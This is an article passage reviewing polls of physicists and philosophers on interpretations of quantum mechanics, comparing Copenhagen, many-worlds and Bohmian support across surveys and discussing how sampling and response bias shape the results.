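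Respondents are much more willing to give a role to measurement than to consciousness. In the Austrian poll, 52 per cent of the 33 respondents said that objects have well-defined properties before and independently of measurement in *some* cases, which suggests that in other cases they don't. As the example of the ammonia molecule showed, someone can think this without bringing in the mind. At most three respondents gave consciousness a physical role.

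### Philosophers

Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. The one on quantum mechanics, as listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offered "hidden-variables, epistemic, many-worlds, or collapse". (Bohm's is a hidden-variable theory, and epistemic views treat the quantum state as knowledge.)

SelfAwarePatterns reports that 22 per cent of the philosophers chose hidden variables, 19 per cent many worlds, 17 per cent collapse and 13 per cent epistemic views, while 24 per cent were agnostic. Philosophers seem to favour hidden variables much more than physicists do, but the comparison is difficult because the philosophers' survey did not offer "Copenhagen" as an option. Given the same options, some physicists who chose Copenhagen would presumably have chosen "epistemic" and others "collapse".

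The survey doesn't show how many philosophers agree with Wigner, because the question had no separate answer for the view that consciousness causes collapse. Philosophers who hold that view would have ticked "collapse", but so would those who agree with Penrose, or with Pearle's theory, in which collapse needs no observer.

Surveys like this one can still correct mistaken impressions. Before the results came out, 57 people on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted the share of respondents who would favour many worlds. Their median forecast was 33 per cent (*PhilPapers survey mini-series*, Metaculus, 2019), but the actual figure was 19.4 per cent.

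### Who answered

Max Tegmark began the modern series of polls at a workshop in Maryland in August 1997. The Copenhagen interpretation received 13 votes and the many-worlds interpretation 8, while 18 people were undecided or chose none of the options. Tegmark saw a "rather striking shift" away from Copenhagen, though he called the poll unscientific and admitted that several people had voted more than once.

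Norsen and Nelson (2013), in *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*, showed how little such a shift may mean. They gave the Austrian questionnaire to roughly 100 people at a conference in Bielefeld, Germany, and 76 filled it in. Bohm's theory, which had received no votes in Austria, won 63 per cent, and Copenhagen fell to 4 per cent. The difference reflected who attended, not a change in physicists' views over two years. The conference was called "Quantum Theory Without Observers III", and several of its organisers were prominent supporters of Bohm's theory.

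Broader samples give more consistent results. Sivasundaram and Nielsen emailed 1,234 physicists of all kinds at eight universities and heard back from 149, of whom 39 per cent preferred Copenhagen and 36 per cent had no preference. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large survey. *Physics Magazine*, which the American Physical Society publishes, posted it online in the summer of 2025, and 1,675 people took part. Many worlds received 11 per cent, and 13 per cent had no opinion. It had no separate question about the observer. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025) describes an earlier poll by some of the same researchers at a conference on black holes, where a third of the people had no opinion on interpretations.

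Support for Copenhagen depends on who is polled, as the table shows. The Czech poll's figure comes from *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2025), which reviews several of these polls.

| Poll | Who answered | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 48 people at a workshop | 27% |
| Schlosshauer and colleagues | 33 people at a conference in Austria | 42% |
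| Norsen and Nelson | 76 people at a conference in Germany | 4% |
| Sivasundaram and Nielsen | 149 physicists from eight universities | 39% |
| *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* | 81 people at a black-hole conference | 28% |
| Jedlička and colleagues | 30 researchers at Czech institutions | 60% |
| *Nature* | 1,101 physicists | 36% |
| Afshordi and colleagues | 1,675 online volunteers | 36% |

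Support for the idea that the observer has a special physical role varies much less. It was below 10 per cent in the Austrian, Bielefeld and Czech polls, although the three groups disagreed sharply about the Copenhagen and Bohm interpretations. This agreement makes the low figure more believable than it would be from any single poll.

Support for giving the observer a role might be higher in a different group. Sommer (2013), in *Another Survey of Foundational Attitudes Towards Quantum Mechanics*, polled 18 people, mostly students, at a meeting in a remote hut in the Black Forest. Two-thirds gave the observer either a role in applying the formalism or a special physical role. Sommer suspects that the meeting's heated debates about mind and body contributed to this result.

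*Nature*'s survey was much larger, but 93 per cent of the people it contacted didn't reply. If the 1,101 who did were a random sample, the 9 per cent figure for a conscious observer would be accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points. But people with unusual views may be more or less likely to reply. If believers in a conscious observer were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be just under 5 per cent. If they were half as likely, it would be about 17 per cent, still a minority.

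Comparisons over time are even less reliable. The Debrief says support for views that treat the wave function as information grew from 7 per cent in 2016 to 17 per cent in *Nature*'s survey, but warns that the methods differed. In the *Physics Magazine* survey, which opened that same summer, QBism, the nearest option, received only 9 per cent. Differences in sample and label can therefore produce an 8-point gap between surveys, almost as large as the supposed 10-point rise.

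### Popularity and truth

Agreement among physicists in these surveys is limited evidence for any interpretation, because most of those who replied to Sivasundaram and Nielsen weren't familiar with the measurement problem, and no experiment has yet decided between the main interpretations. In the Austrian poll, 58 per cent said that personal philosophical prejudice plays a large part in the choice of interpretation.

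Maudlin told Gizmodo that physicists "do not think clearly" about the foundations of quantum theory, and that *Nature*'s categories encouraged contradictory answers. The Czech answers about completeness suggest that his harsh judgment is at least partly right.

The low support for a conscious observer is some evidence that no convincing experiment has shown that consciousness collapses quantum states. If one had, many more physicists would presumably believe it. But the polls add very little, because we can check the experiments directly.

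The survey results may reflect physicists' education more than a comparison of the interpretations. Almost 80 per cent of the physicists who answered Sivasundaram and Nielsen's survey had never changed their interpretation. Jedlička and colleagues point out that university courses teach the Copenhagen interpretation by default, so many of its supporters may never have compared it with any other.
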